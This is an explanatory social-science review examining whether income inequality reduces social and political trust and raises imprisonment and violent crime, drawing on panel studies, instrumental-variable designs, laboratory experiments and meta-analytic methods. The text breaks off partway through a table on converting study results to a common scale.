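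The most serious alternative is that trust causes equality. Trust makes voters more willing to pay for benefits, and it may also help trade unions and employers agree on wages. Bergh and Bjørnskov (2014), in *Trust, welfare states and income equality*, tried to separate the two directions of causation statistically across many countries. They concluded that trust makes incomes more equal, but that neither equality nor a large welfare state raises trust. Gangl et al. dispute this, arguing that Bergh and Bjørnskov's own main estimates show the welfare state counteracting the harm that unequal market incomes do to trust.

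Following countries over time does not settle whether rising inequality reduces trust, because voters who lose trust may vote to cut benefits and so increase inequality. Gangl et al. compare trust with the previous year's inequality, but trust changes so slowly that a one-year gap does little to rule this out. Olivera reduces this problem more by using incomes before taxes and benefits, which benefit cuts do not directly change. Barone and Mocetti, who use an instrumental variable, and Albertazzi and colleagues, who use an experiment, try more directly to isolate the effect of inequality.

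Reverse causation would make the link between inequality and trust look stronger than it is, and so would growing diversity if it reduces trust. Both are therefore bigger problems for the negative estimates of Gangl et al. and of Gould and Hijzen than for the null results. Errors in measuring inequality, short study periods and failure to control for economic growth are bigger problems for the null results. That last problem can't explain Olivera's null result, though, because he controlled for national income.

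### Trust in parliaments and parties

Political trust seems to respond to inequality faster than social trust does. Researchers studied political trust in 22 countries using the 2014, 2016 and 2018 rounds of the European Social Survey. They averaged people's trust in parliament, politicians and parties, each rated from 0 to 10, and measured inequality with the 80:20 ratio. Their models included a constant for each country and one for each round, and controlled for economic performance and personal characteristics such as income and education.

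When the ratio rose by 1, political trust fell by 0.24 points on a scale of 0 to 10 (p = 0.012). In Lithuania, the ratio rose by 0.99 between 2014 and 2018, which implies a fall in trust of 0.23 points. In Estonia, it dropped from 6.48 to 5.07, which implies a rise in trust of 0.33 points. These changes are modest, but large increases in inequality over four years are unusual.

The researchers thought inequality might make people feel powerless. The survey asked how much say the political system gives "people like you", and people felt they had less say when inequality rose. This feeling accounted for about half of the fall in political trust. Overall, rising inequality reduced trust about twice as much among people on the left as among everyone else, as expected if the left cares more about equality. But the part of the fall explained by feeling powerless was about the same size in both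 groups. People who don't object to inequality itself may still object when they think the rich have more influence over the government.

This evidence is also limited, because each country contributes only two or three points in time and changes within countries made up just 1.6% of the variation in political trust. An election or scandal that coincided with a change in inequality could affect the estimate, although the result held when the researchers left out each country in turn, and when they controlled for asylum applications and the quality of democracy. The finding about powerlessness is weaker, because distrust of politicians may itself lead people to say they have no influence.

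Political and social trust may behave differently because they concern different things. A government can raise taxes, cut benefits or bail out a bank, so voters have someone to blame when the gap between rich and poor widens, and they can change their minds within months. A widening gap gives them no obvious reason to think that strangers are more likely to cheat them. Beliefs about strangers probably depend more on upbringing, education and years of everyday experience. The political trust data fit this explanation, since only 4% of inequality's effect on political trust came through lower social trust. Rising inequality could therefore lower trust in parliament within a few years and leave people's trust in one another almost unchanged.

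## Whether inequality fills prisons

Governments control imprisonment much more directly than they control crime or trust. Legislators decide which offences carry a prison sentence, judges choose the sentence, and parole boards often decide how much of it the prisoner serves. The imprisonment rate can therefore rise while crime falls.

Suppose a country has 5,000 crimes a year per 100,000 people. The police make an arrest for one crime in five, one arrest in ten leads to prison, and the average prison stay is 1.5 years. Each year 100 people per 100,000 enter prison, so the imprisonment rate settles at 150 per 100,000. Crime then falls by a fifth, to 4,000, and the police still make an arrest for one crime in five. But new laws double the share of arrests that lead to prison and lengthen the average stay to 2.5 years. Now 160 people per 100,000 enter prison each year, and the imprisonment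 rate settles at 400, more than two and a half times as high as before, although there is less crime.

In *Economic Inequality and the Rise in U.S. Imprisonment*, Western, Kleykamp and Rosenfeld (2004) describe two ways in which inequality could raise imprisonment. It could push people at the bottom into crime, which would increase arrests and convictions. Or it could lead to harsher punishment through fear of the poor, as threat theories hold.

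### The American prison boom

From 1925 to 1975 the United States had about 100 prisoners per 100,000 people. By 2008 the rate was more than five times as high. Neal and Rick (2023), in *The Role of Policy in Prison Growth and Decline*, show that crime can't explain most of this increase. Between the early 1980s and the early 2000s, arrests per person stayed about the same for violent crime and fell considerably for property crime. Drug arrests rose, but too little to account for an imprisonment rate that more than doubled between 1985 and 2005. The main change was that people arrested for all kinds of offences could expect to spend longer in prison. Neal and Rick think sentencing policy was beyond debate the main cause of the growth in the 1980s and 1990s, though they see room to debate whether it accounts for 70% or 90% of it.

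Several laws were responsible. States introduced minimum sentences, longer terms for repeat offenders (most famously California's "three strikes" law of 1994) and limits on early release. A federal law of 1994 offered money for new prisons to states that made prisoners serve most of their sentences, and 22 states quickly passed laws that qualified. The crime wave of the 1980s and 1990s probably added to the effect by leaving more people with criminal records, which exposed them to the harsher penalties for reoffending.

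This evidence makes it unlikely that inequality filled American prisons mainly by increasing crime. It doesn't rule out the second possibility, since fear of the poor may have been one reason legislators passed these laws. But there were other motives for limiting judges' discretion. Progressive activists thought that discretion encouraged racial discrimination, while many of their opponents thought it made judges too lenient.

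The inequality theory also fits the earlier half-century poorly. In the late 1920s the top 1% of Americans received about a fifth of all income, roughly the same share as in recent years, yet the imprisonment rate was less than a third of today's. Any effect of inequality on punishment must therefore depend heavily on other circumstances.

### Low pay or inequality?

Western and colleagues calculated yearly prison admission rates for men of different ages, races and levels of education, whereas earlier researchers had mostly compared imprisonment with economic conditions in whole states or the whole country. Nearly all the growth in the risk of imprisonment between 1983 and 1999 was among men who had not been to college. Admissions were higher among black men when wages and employment were lower, and among white men when hourly wages were lower. Western and colleagues estimate that admissions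 in the late 1990s would have been 15 to 20 percent lower if wages and employment had stayed at 1980s levels.

That effect is substantial, but the prison boom would have happened without it. The imprisonment rate in the late 1990s was around 450 per 100,000. If 15 to 20 percent fewer people had entered prison and stayed just as long, the rate would eventually have been between 360 and 380, still more than three times its level in the early 1970s.

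The estimate also concerns low pay and joblessness, not inequality as such. If wages had risen for everybody but fastest at the top, inequality would have increased, but the model of Western and colleagues would have predicted fewer admissions because men without a college education were earning more. The title of their later journal article, *Did falling wages and employment increase U.S. imprisonment?* (2006), describes the question more accurately than the original title does.

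More recent trends also point to conditions at the bottom. Christopher Muller and Alexander Roehrkasse analysed decades of prison records and population surveys. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Class surges as factor in who gets sent to prison* (2025), they found that the number of white Americans without a college education who entered prison each year rose from about 60,000 in 1984 to about 160,000 in 2019. Imprisonment has fallen among black Americans this century, and differences in imprisonment by education are now larger than differences by race for all major crimes.

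Muller notes that the economic prospects of white Americans born poor have worsened while those of black Americans born poor have improved, but he does not claim to know the cause. Part of the change may come from rising college attendance. Those who don't go to college are becoming a smaller and probably more disadvantaged part of the population, so their risk of imprisonment could rise even if nobody's circumstances had changed.

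The geography of imprisonment has changed in a similar way. *Are the geographic disparities in U.S. violent crime rising?* finds that imprisonment rates were unrelated to local income per person in 1983 but were higher in poorer areas by 2016. This is also evidence about poverty rather than inequality.

Two studies try to separate inequality from other influences on imprisonment in the American states, and they disagree about how much it has mattered recently. Phelps and Pager (2016), in *Inequality and Punishment*, examined state imprisonment rates from 1980 to 2013. They found that violent crime, racial composition and Republican political dominance mattered throughout the period, while economic inequality and the condition of state budgets became more important after 2000.

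In *Poverty, Inequality, and Incarceration* (2024), Sutton and Routon used a panel of states and cross-sections of state and county prisons. In all three samples, imprisonment rose with poverty, inequality or both. The relationship with inequality held across the country, while the relationship with poverty varied more by region. But they found that the effect of poverty grew in the early 21st century and the effect of inequality shrank.

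The two studies used different data and methods, so each result could be correct for its own model. Unequal states often have a lot of poverty too, and a statistical model can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Still, the estimates differ on the direction of change, which is a reason not to rely much on either.

### Where the boom was largest

Petach and Pena's *Local Labor Market Inequality in the Age of Mass Incarceration* makes the strongest American case that inequality itself fills prisons. It uses census data from 1950 to 2010 and divides the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where people live and work. Its models include a constant for each zone and each year and control for unemployment, income, education, industry and racial composition.

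After 1970, imprisonment increased more in the more unequal zones. Controlling for violent crime, each extra Gini point went with an additional increase of about 56 prisoners per 100,000 working-age people, with a 95% range of roughly 24 to 89. Without that control, the estimate was only about a tenth higher, which suggests that the relationship has more to do with punishment than with violence. Neither estimate controls for property or drug crime, though.

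Petach and Pena see this as support for a threat theory, in which privileged groups used tough laws to protect their position after the civil rights movement. Their results by race fit that theory. Where white poverty was high relative to non-white poverty, imprisonment rose among non-white people but did not change significantly among white people.

However, the design doesn't show what happens when inequality rises. Petach and Pena gave each zone a single inequality figure, its average Gini after 1970, so they tested whether imprisonment rose more in already unequal places during the national boom. Imprisonment rose most in the South, which was more unequal but also had its own racial history and harsh state laws. Imprisonment after 1970 could also have affected the average Gini over the same years. Petach and Pena themselves warn against reading too much causation into their estimates.

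Another difficulty is that the census counts prisoners where the prison is, not where they used to live, so a poor rural area that gets a new prison will appear to have become more punitive. This probably doesn't explain Petach and Pena's main result, because they obtained similar estimates with another dataset that records which county sent each person to prison. They also had to estimate the number of prisoners from 1990 onwards, because the census no longer separated them from people in other institutions.

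### Punishment in other countries

The correlation between inequality and imprisonment is strong among rich countries at one point in time, but it is much less clear in studies that cover more years or more of the world.

The sociologist John Sutton (not the Sutton of Sutton and Routon) followed fifteen rich democracies in *The Political Economy of Imprisonment in Affluent Western Democracies, 1960–1990* (2004). Imprisonment seemed to rise with unemployment, as Rusche and Kirchheimer's theory predicts, but the relationship largely disappeared when he accounted for political institutions. Countries with strong unions and left-wing parties tended to have both less unemployment and fewer prisoners. This supports the institutional explanation of Lacey and colleagues. It is also a reason for caution about the American results, because a study of one country can't show how much its national institutions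 matter.

In *Inequality and punishment* (2020), Karstedt used a global sample and several measures of both inequality and punishment. She describes the link between the two as "tenuous and elusive" and finds that it depends heavily on context. In a 2021 article with the same title, she calls this a paradox, because prisons everywhere hold mostly poor, unemployed and badly educated people.

The paradox is easier to understand if we separate who goes to prison from how many people go. One country might have 60 prisoners per 100,000 people and another 600, with four-fifths of the prisoners in both coming from the poorest fifth of the population. The poorest fifth would then supply four times its share of prisoners and everyone else a quarter of theirs, so a poor person in either country would be sixteen times as likely to be in prison as someone from the rest of the population. Poverty matters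 equally in both countries, so it doesn't explain why the second has ten times as many prisoners per person.

Legal and political history may explain some of the difference. D'Amico and Williamson, in *An Empirical Examination of Institutions and Cross-Country Incarceration Rates*, compared many countries using data from 2001 to 2011. Incarceration rates were lower in countries whose legal systems came from the civil-law tradition, which relies on written codes, as in France, and in countries that had spent fewer years under communism. Economic performance and economic institutions were not correlated with incarceration rates.

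These results suggest two reasons why the rich-country correlation may be misleading. The English-speaking countries are relatively unequal and have common-law systems, which rely more on judges' past decisions, so an effect of legal tradition may be mistaken for an effect of inequality. The effect of communism also fits Saunders's finding that the correlation was weak until he removed five formerly communist countries. But legal tradition can't be the whole explanation, because America's hardly changed while its imprisonment rate rose fivefold. D'Amico and Williamson's null result is also only indirect evidence about inequality, because it concerns economic performance rather than the distribution of income.

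Clegg, Spitz and colleagues (2024), in *Punishment in Modern Societies*, criticise the whole field for inferring causes from correlations. They argue that this happens partly because researchers often have data only for recent years and developed countries. They also point out that the United States no longer has the world's highest incarceration rate. El Salvador overtook it after the government began mass arrests of suspected gang members in 2022. Its prison population more than doubled within about two years, far too quickly for a change in inequality to explain it.

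### How prison affects inequality

Karstedt argues that growth in imprisonment is better understood as a cause of inequality than a consequence. The most direct mechanism is lower earnings after release. Western (2002) used a long-running survey of young Americans and found that former prisoners' wages grew slowly. He argues that prison keeps them out of the steady jobs in which young men usually get pay rises. The Economic Policy Institute's *The carceral state and the labor market* adds that prisoners miss work experience and training. Men who go to prison may have had worse prospects anyway, so prison may not explain the whole difference in wages.

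The consequences are largest for groups in which prison is common. In Western's data, a quarter of the black men without a college education were in prison or jail at the time of at least one interview between 1979 and 1998. He concludes that the damage to their wages widened the national pay gap between racial groups. *Beyond crime and punishment* (Western and Pettit, 2002) reports that young black men who had dropped out of school were more likely to be in prison than in work, even during the economic boom of the 1990s.

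Imprisonment also hides inequality, because most household surveys leave out people in prison. Western and Pettit (2010) explain in *Incarceration & social inequality* that prisoners come from the poorest groups but are not counted in any official measure of poverty or unemployment.

These two effects distort the figures in opposite directions. For example, suppose the poorest person in the village with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 goes to prison and loses his income.

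| Situation | Gini |
|---|---|
| Before he goes to prison | 0.50 |
| While he is in prison, if the survey leaves him out | 0.44 |
| While he is in prison, if the survey counts his income as zero | 0.58 |
| After his release, when he earns 5 instead of 10 | 0.54 |

Inequality seems to fall when he enters prison, although he has become poorer. After his release, it is higher than before he went in. A researcher would find that the village's measured inequality moved in the opposite direction to imprisonment in the same year, but in the same direction as past imprisonment.

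Leaving out inmates barely changes the national Gini, because American prisons and jails together hold well under 1% of the population. The omission matters much more in the study by Western and colleagues, which concerns the men most likely to be in prison. If wage surveys lose the lowest earners, average wages among the remaining men look better than they should, and the study may miss some of the harm from falling pay. But men who have already been in prison earn less and are more likely to return, which makes low wages look like a cause of imprisonment even where they are partly a result of it.

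### Fewer prisoners while inequality stayed high

The number of American prisoners peaked in 2009. *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow 2025), which has the latest full official figures, reports that the imprisonment rate fell 25%, from 479 per 100,000 at the end of 2013 to 360 at the end of 2023. *Jail Inmates in 2024* (Zeng 2026) reports that the incarceration rate in local jails, which mostly hold people awaiting trial or serving short sentences, also fell, from 234 per 100,000 in 2014 to 194 in 2024. Inequality did not fall during these years, and the Census Bureau's Gini for household income stayed between 0.46 and 0.50.

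The pandemic accounts for much of the drop. The total number of prisoners, including those with short sentences, fell by about 323,000 between 2013 and 2023. About 209,000 of that came in 2020, when many states released prisoners early and courts delayed hearings. The number rose by 2% in 2022 and again in 2023, when prisons admitted 472,300 people and released 453,200. But it had already fallen by 9% between 2013 and 2019, so the pandemic accelerated an existing decline.

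In *Why America's prisons are shrinking and racial gaps are closing*, Light and Robey (2026) studied the years before the pandemic. For each type of offence, they separated changes in crime from changes in the chance of arrest and in the chance that an arrest led to prison.

| Offence | Change in prison admissions, 2000–2019 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | −28% | Less crime |
| Property | −40% | Less crime |
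| Drugs | −46% | Fewer arrests, and fewer arrests leading to prison |

For violent and property crime, the police were about as likely to make an arrest in 2019 as in 2000, and an arrest was slightly more likely to lead to prison. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Incarceration rates are declining* reports that average sentences for most crimes were no shorter. Surveys suggest that drug use increased, but police made fewer drug arrests and courts sent fewer of those arrested to prison, especially if they were black.

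Duxbury (2025), in *Why are state prison populations shrinking?*, gives somewhat more credit to reform than Light and Robey, who doubt that prominent reforms made much difference because most excluded people convicted of violent or other serious offences. The yearly growth in state imprisonment slowed and then turned into a decline. Duxbury finds that falling property crime explains 43% to 60% of this change and sentencing reforms another 12% to 16%, with the reforms having their largest effects in the Midwest and South. Both studies find that less crime was the largest single reason for the decline.

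The decline is evidence against the idea that high inequality keeps pushing imprisonment up through crime, because crime fell. It is weaker evidence against the idea that inequality makes punishment harsher. American courts still punish serious offences about as severely as they did in 2000, and the United States has 360 prisoners per 100,000 people, while many European countries have long had fewer than 130. Continuing inequality might explain why sentences have stayed long, but the laws of the 1980s and 1990s might also explain it. Many of those laws remain in force and would keep prisons full even if the fears that produced them had disappeared.

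## Natural and randomised experiments on inequality

Sentencing laws, drug markets and culture can all change at the same time as inequality. Comparing a place with its own past doesn't separate their effects from those of inequality, so some researchers use natural or randomised experiments. In a natural experiment, an outside force from history or the wider economy changes inequality, and researchers use it as an instrumental variable. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to experience more inequality than others.

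### Mexico's drug war

In *Income Inequality and Violent Crime* (2015), Enamorado, López-Calva and colleagues studied 2,372 Mexican municipalities from 1990 to 2010. Killings in Mexico rose sharply after the government sent the army against drug traffickers in December 2006. The Mexican census measures income poorly, so they used household surveys to work out how income depends on housing, possessions and family characteristics, then applied the result to census data to estimate each municipality's Gini coefficient.

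In a simple comparison of changes between 2006 and 2010, each one-point rise in the Gini was associated with about one fewer drug-related homicide per 100,000 people. Enamorado and colleagues suspect reverse causation, because rich families can afford to leave a violent town, and their departure lowers its Gini. They cite an estimate that about 265,000 people moved between 2005 and 2010 out of fear of organised crime.

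They therefore needed a prediction of inequality that local violence could not influence. They divided each municipality's households into ten income groups in a starting year and found where each group stood in the national income distribution. They then calculated what each group's income would have been if it had grown at the same rate as incomes at that point in the distribution nationally. They used the Gini coefficient of these hypothetical incomes as their instrument.

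Suppose that, across the country, incomes of up to 20 grow by half, incomes from 21 to 50 grow by a fifth, and higher incomes don't grow. In a village with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, the predicted incomes are 15, 30, 36, 48 and 100, so the Gini is predicted to fall from 0.50 to 0.41. In a richer village where everyone earns more than 50, the Gini is predicted to stay the same. These predictions use only national trends and each village's starting incomes, so a crime wave in either village would not alter them.

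Enamorado and colleagues used only the part of the actual change in inequality that this prediction explains, and controlled for poverty, median income, literacy and public spending. The table shows the change in yearly homicides per 100,000 people for each extra Gini point.

| Homicides and period | Simple regression | With the instrument | 95% range with the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-related, 2006–10 | −1.0 | +10.6 | 0.2 to 20.9 |
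| Other, 2006–10 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 to 2.9 |
| All, 2005–10 | −0.6 | +6.2 | 0.4 to 12.0 |
| All, 2000–10 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| All, 1990–2010 | −0.1 | +0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The estimate for 1990–2010 is modest, at about 4% of Mexico's homicide rate in 2000, which is close to Neumayer's highest fixed-effects estimate for robbery. The estimates for the drug war are more than ten times as large, which Enamorado and colleagues attribute to the spread of gangs. As trafficking organisations split up and moved into new areas, they made it easier to take up crime, while wider income gaps made crime more rewarding. If this is right, rising inequality may do little harm in ordinary times but a lot when organised crime is recruiting.

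The drug-war figures are very imprecise, though. The estimates for drug-related and other homicides should add up to roughly the estimate for all homicides, but they add up to 11.0 and the estimate for all homicides is 6.2. The periods they cover start a year apart, which may explain some of the difference. The instrument also predicts inequality less well after 2005 than over the whole period. In rural municipalities the result is too uncertain to be useful, while in urban ones an extra Gini point added about five drug-related homicides and two other homicides per 100,000 people.

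### Ten more killings or 36% more?

The published article, *Income inequality and violent crime* (Enamorado, Lopez-Calva and colleagues, 2016), reports that one extra Gini point between 2007 and 2010 increased drug-related homicides by more than 36%. The working paper gave the increase as more than 10 per 100,000 people.

These figures would agree only if the 36% applied to a rate of about 29 drug-related homicides per 100,000. The working paper's national counts imply a rate of only about 2.6 in 2007 and 14 in 2010, so a 36% increase would have meant about one extra killing per 100,000 at the 2007 rate and five at the 2010 rate. For a typical municipality, the published estimate is much smaller than the working paper's. A likely reason is that a few extremely violent places can dominate a model of the number of killings but have less influence on a model of percentage changes.

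Even the smaller estimate is hard to believe for the country as a whole. The average municipal Gini fell by 3.7 points between 2005 and 2010, while drug-related homicides rose by about 10 per 100,000. Had inequality stayed the same, an effect of 10.6 homicides per 100,000 for each Gini point would have made that increase about 49, and an effect of 36% per point would have made the 2010 rate about three times as high as it was. Enamorado and colleagues accept that violence might have risen even more if inequality had not fallen. But their method compares municipalities, and gangs can move their fights between towns, so inequality may have affected where the killings happened more than how many there were.

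### Other ways the instrument could affect violence

Like the coffee price, national income trends don't depend on local crime, so the instrument deals well with reverse causation. But it may be linked to violence in ways other than through inequality.

The prediction depends on each municipality's initial mix of incomes, and places with different mixes also differ in other ways. For example, an industrial city near the American border may have a different mix of incomes from a farming district in the south, but it may also lie on a smuggling route and depend on exports to the United States. If traffickers began fighting over such cities after 2006, killings would have risen there whatever happened to inequality. In 2010, four states with 11% of the country's people had 41% of its homicides.

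Studying changes within municipalities removes the effect of permanent differences between them, but not this problem. Each municipality contributes only one change for 2005–10, so the model can't account for differences in where violence was already heading. When Enamorado and colleagues controlled for each municipality's initial Gini, the estimate for drug-related homicides rose from 10.6 to 15.5. That is reassuring, but places with the same Gini can have very different income distributions, as the village did before and after the landlord took over. It would be more convincing to test whether violence was already worsening before 2005 in the municipalities where inequality was predicted to rise afterwards.

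National trends also change poor people's pay, which could affect crime even if nobody compared themselves with the rich. Enamorado and colleagues control for poverty and conclude that their result mainly reflects the rich getting richer. But violence can also increase poverty, so controlling for poverty may remove one bias and introduce another.

### Colonial history as an instrument

Schargrodsky and Freira (2023), in *Inequality and Crime in Latin America and the Caribbean*, use much older events. They focus on Latin America, but their instrumental estimates for homicide compare 73 countries worldwide. Their three instruments are whether the country was a colony, the number of enslaved Africans it received relative to its population, and, for former colonies in the Americas, the native population in 1500 divided by the total population in 1850, used as a measure of forced native labour.

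The idea is that colonial rulers concentrated wealth in a few hands and that the pattern has lasted. This part of the argument fits the data well. Former colonies have Ginis about 14 points higher than other countries after accounting for the two measures of slavery, and the three instruments together explain about 69% of the variation in inequality. Each extra Gini point predicted by the instruments is associated with 0.85 more homicides per 100,000 people (95% range about 0.5 to 1.2).

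But colonial rule and slavery could raise homicide today in many ways besides inequality, such as weak courts, corruption, ethnic divisions or a tradition of violence. Schargrodsky and Freira acknowledge this and make several checks. Their estimate hardly changes when they control for the quality of government, and it stays positive when they allow the instruments to have a moderate effect of their own on crime. The three instruments also give consistent results, but this offers limited reassurance because all three measure the legacy of colonialism and could bias the estimate in the same direction.

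Regional differences are a bigger problem. In Schargrodsky and Freira's simple regressions, which cover 125 countries, an extra Gini point is associated with 0.84 more homicides per 100,000. This falls to 0.43 when they allow each continent to have its own baseline level of violence. With the same inequality and controls, Latin America and the Caribbean then have about 13 more homicides per 100,000 than western Europe. The instrumental estimates do not make this adjustment. Since the instruments largely separate the Americas and other former colonies from Europe, the instrumental estimate of 0.85 may include the effects of drug trafficking, guns and other causes of violence in Latin America.

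They describe their instrumental estimates as close to the simple ones, which is true for homicide but not for crime in general. In 35 countries with surveys of victims, each Gini point predicted by the instruments raises the share of families that suffered a crime in the past year by 1.9 percentage points. The main simple estimate is only 0.65 points, and the 95% ranges don't overlap.

Even if the instruments are valid, they estimate the effect of centuries of high inequality. A country's colonial past doesn't change, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of inequality rising over a decade or two. The Mexican study is better evidence on that question, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

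### Technology, inequality and trust

The best-known natural experiment on trust uses technological change. Barone and Mocetti (2016), in *Inequality and trust*, first compared each country with its own past and found that trust fell as inequality rose, but only in developed countries. When they then used each advanced economy's predicted exposure to technological change as an instrument for its inequality, the estimated harm to trust was larger.

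Technology can widen income gaps by raising demand for some workers and reducing it for others. When offices adopt computers, for example, programmers may earn more and filing clerks less, so a country that starts with many clerks is more exposed than one with few. Measures of exposure usually combine this starting mix of jobs or industries with technological trends from outside the country. The Mexican instrument similarly combines starting incomes with national trends. In both cases, the starting conditions are a greater concern than the outside trends because they may be related to many other features of a place.

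The larger estimate could mean that errors in measuring inequality had hidden part of its effect, since a good instrument corrects for such errors. That would help explain why several studies of changes over time, including Olivera's, found no effect.

It could also mean that technology reduces trust in other ways. A factory closure can break up friendships and clubs as well as lowering wages, and workers who fear for their jobs may become more suspicious even if they keep them. Television and the internet have changed how people spend their evenings and what they hear about strangers. If countries exposed to one kind of technology are also exposed to others, the instrument would blame inequality for all of this. (Studies of robots and crime face a similar difficulty, because robots change employment as well as inequality.)

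The instrument could also understate the harm from inequality. New technology makes countries richer and encourages people to stay in education, and Gangl et al. found that prosperity and education both go with higher trust. Nobody can know in advance which effects are larger, so Barone and Mocetti's result is evidence that something about technological change reduces trust in rich countries, and inequality is a plausible explanation but not the only one.

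Their estimate also covers only changes in inequality linked to technology, because an instrument can only be used to estimate the effect of the changes it causes. Inequality that grows because a government cuts taxes on the rich could affect trust differently, especially if people consider one cause fairer than the other.

### Two charts of English incomes

A randomised experiment avoids these problems by choosing at random what each person sees. In *Income inequality and social trust*, Albertazzi, Lown and Mengel (2025) recruited 640 British people online and showed each a chart of incomes in an English borough. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed that most people can be trusted.

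About half the participants, 318 people, saw only a chart. Those who saw the more unequal borough were 0.24 standard deviations less trusting than those who saw the more equal one, with a 95% range from almost zero to 0.47. The difference grew to between 0.28 and 0.41 when Albertazzi and colleagues controlled for income and other characteristics. For comparison, people with high incomes were about 0.5 standard deviations more trusting than people with low incomes.

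However, the charts differed in average income as well as inequality. The supposedly more equal area was Kensington and Chelsea in London, with an average income of £178,000, and the more unequal one was Norwich South, with an average of £26,000. Albertazzi and colleagues chose them because they had the highest and lowest average incomes. Participants may have trusted people less after seeing the Norwich chart because it showed a poor place, perhaps one they associated with crime, rather than because it showed an unequal one.

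The labels also depend on how the charts looked. In a separate test with 108 people, 84% thought the Norwich chart was more unequal, so the experiment changed how much inequality most people saw. But average income also differed nearly sevenfold between the charts, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of perceived inequality. A cleaner design would show two boroughs with the same average income but different spreads of income.

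The other 322 participants saw the same charts with their own approximate position marked in red. An ordinary earner ranked high in Norwich and low in Kensington. In this group, people who saw the unequal Norwich chart were 0.24 standard deviations more trusting than those who saw the Kensington chart, whereas in the first group the Norwich chart had lowered trust. If the two effects simply add up, ranking high raised trust by about 0.48 standard deviations, twice as much as seeing the unequal chart reduced it.

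This finding helps rule out one explanation for the main result. Even without the red figure, some participants must have worked out roughly where they stood, which should have made the Norwich group more trusting, not less. The finding also suggests that people respond more to their own position than to the overall distribution, as theories of relative deprivation predict for those at the bottom.

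### Games with unequal pay

Laboratory games measure what people do with real money instead of what they say about strangers. *Inequality, Fairness and Social Capital* (Fehr, Rau and colleagues, 2018) reports a two-stage experiment with 636 German students. In the first stage, pairs of students earned money by moving on-screen sliders to the correct position.

Some students were paid for each slider, and most earned between about €5 and €7. Others competed in four rounds, each paying the winner €3.00 and the loser €0.30. The winner also got extra time in the next round, taken from the loser, so an early lead was very hard to overturn. Typical winners finished with €12.00 and losers with €1.20, although they had worked about equally hard. The students rated the fairness of the competition at 2.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for payment per slider.

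Each student then had €6 and could keep it or hand it all to a partner. If he handed it over, the experimenters tripled it to €18 and the partner decided how much to give back. Handing over the money is a sign of trust, because the partner could keep everything. (The students chose what to do in both roles before learning which one they would have.)

| First stage | Partner in the trust game | Share who handed over the money | Average amount returned |
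|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for each slider | Same person | 71% | €6.41 |
| Unfair competition | Same person | 53% | €5.50 |
| Unfair competition | New person | 65% | €6.61 |

Unfair competition reduced trust by 18 percentage points when students stayed with the same partner. With a new partner, trust was only 6 points lower than among students paid for each slider, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Losing to someone made students trust that person less, but did not clearly reduce their trust in others. Fehr and colleagues added the new-partner sessions later and ran some of them in another city, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between the first two rows.

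The new partners resemble the strangers in the standard trust question more closely. Most people who lose ground in an unequal economy will never meet those who gained from it, and a stranger on a train probably did not cause their loss. The experiment also combined a wide income gap with competition and unfair rules. Fehr and colleagues found no sign that the size of the gap alone reduced trust. Among students paid for each slider, trust was slightly higher in pairs with larger gaps.

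Public-goods games test cooperation in a group. Each player has some tokens, keeps some and puts the rest into a common pot, and every player benefits from the pot. A player's earnings are:

`earnings = tokens - contribution + m*(total contributions)`

Suppose there are four players and `m` is 0.5. A player who contributes one token gets back only half a token, but the group gets two in total. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, yet each player earns more by keeping his own tokens.

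Suppose each player has 20 tokens and contributes half. The pot contains 40 tokens, and the group earns 120 in total. If one player instead has 50 tokens and the others have 10 each, the poorer players might still contribute half, or 5 each, while the rich one contributes 15. The pot contains only 30 tokens and the group earns 110, although the rich player has given three times as much as anyone else.

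This invented example follows a pattern that Xu and Marandola (2023) found in *The (negative) effects of inequality on Social Capital*, a review of 44 experiments. The rich often gave at least as much as the poor, but not a large enough share of their money to make up for what the poor could no longer give. Inequality reduced cooperation in 15 of the 18 experiments that measured it, although at least one of these declines could have been due to chance. In a 2015 network experiment, cooperation fell only when players could see how much the others had.

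Evidence on trust is more mixed. Unequal endowments had fairly small effects when players got them by luck, and larger effects when a player was partly responsible for a partner's poverty. In a 2013 experiment, inequality reduced trust only when players knew how rich their partners were. Xu and Marandola's conclusion that there is "compelling evidence" of harm to trust therefore seems too strong, and they also say the effects are less clear than one might expect. Cooperation also differs from trust, since players may contribute less simply because they have less.

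### From a few minutes to several decades

Xu and Marandola argue that if small gaps in a laboratory have visible effects, the much larger gaps outside may have larger effects. That is possible, but people in a laboratory have little else to think about, and outside it they may not notice a rise in inequality. Someone who has just looked at a chart of incomes may also still be thinking of the people in it when a survey asks about "most people".

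Experiments that ask people about trust a few minutes after they see a chart of incomes show that this information can change their answers. They don't show whether the change lasts until the next day, or what happens when everyone in a country experiences rising inequality together. In that case, employers, schools and governments also respond over the years, and their responses might cancel out the effect or make it worse.

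Albertazzi and colleagues also have some evidence on longer exposure, from a survey of about 6,900 young people in England. Those in more unequal regions were not significantly less trusting, though many had presumably lived there for years. The test is weak because England has only nine regions, and people may care more about inequality in their own neighbourhood. Still, the survey's most pessimistic plausible estimate is that trust falls by 0.02 standard deviations per Gini point. At that rate, regional inequality would have to rise by about 12 points to reduce trust as much as the chart did.

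## Meta-analyses and publication bias

The survey of English regions is too imprecise to settle whether inequality reduces trust, and many other studies of inequality have the same problem. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, which gives a more precise estimate than most single studies do. It can also show why results differ, for example because some studies compare countries and others follow them over time. But if most of the studies share a mistake, the average will contain it too.

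### Converting results to a common scale

Studies of inequality and crime rarely measure the same thing. One may report extra burglaries per Gini point, and another the percentage change in robbery for each 1% rise in the 80:20 ratio. Nobody can average those two numbers, so economists often convert each result into a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two things after holding other measured factors constant. Haghnejad and Farahati (2024) give the formulas in *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research*:

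`r = t / sqrt(t^2 + df)`

`SE = sqrt((1 - r^2) / df)`

Here `t` is the study's estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate. `df` is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities estimated. `SE` is the standard error of the partial correlation `r`. The table shows the conversion for two invented results.

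| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 12 more burglaries per 100,000 people for each Gini point | 0.2% more robbery for each 1% rise in the 80:20 ratio |
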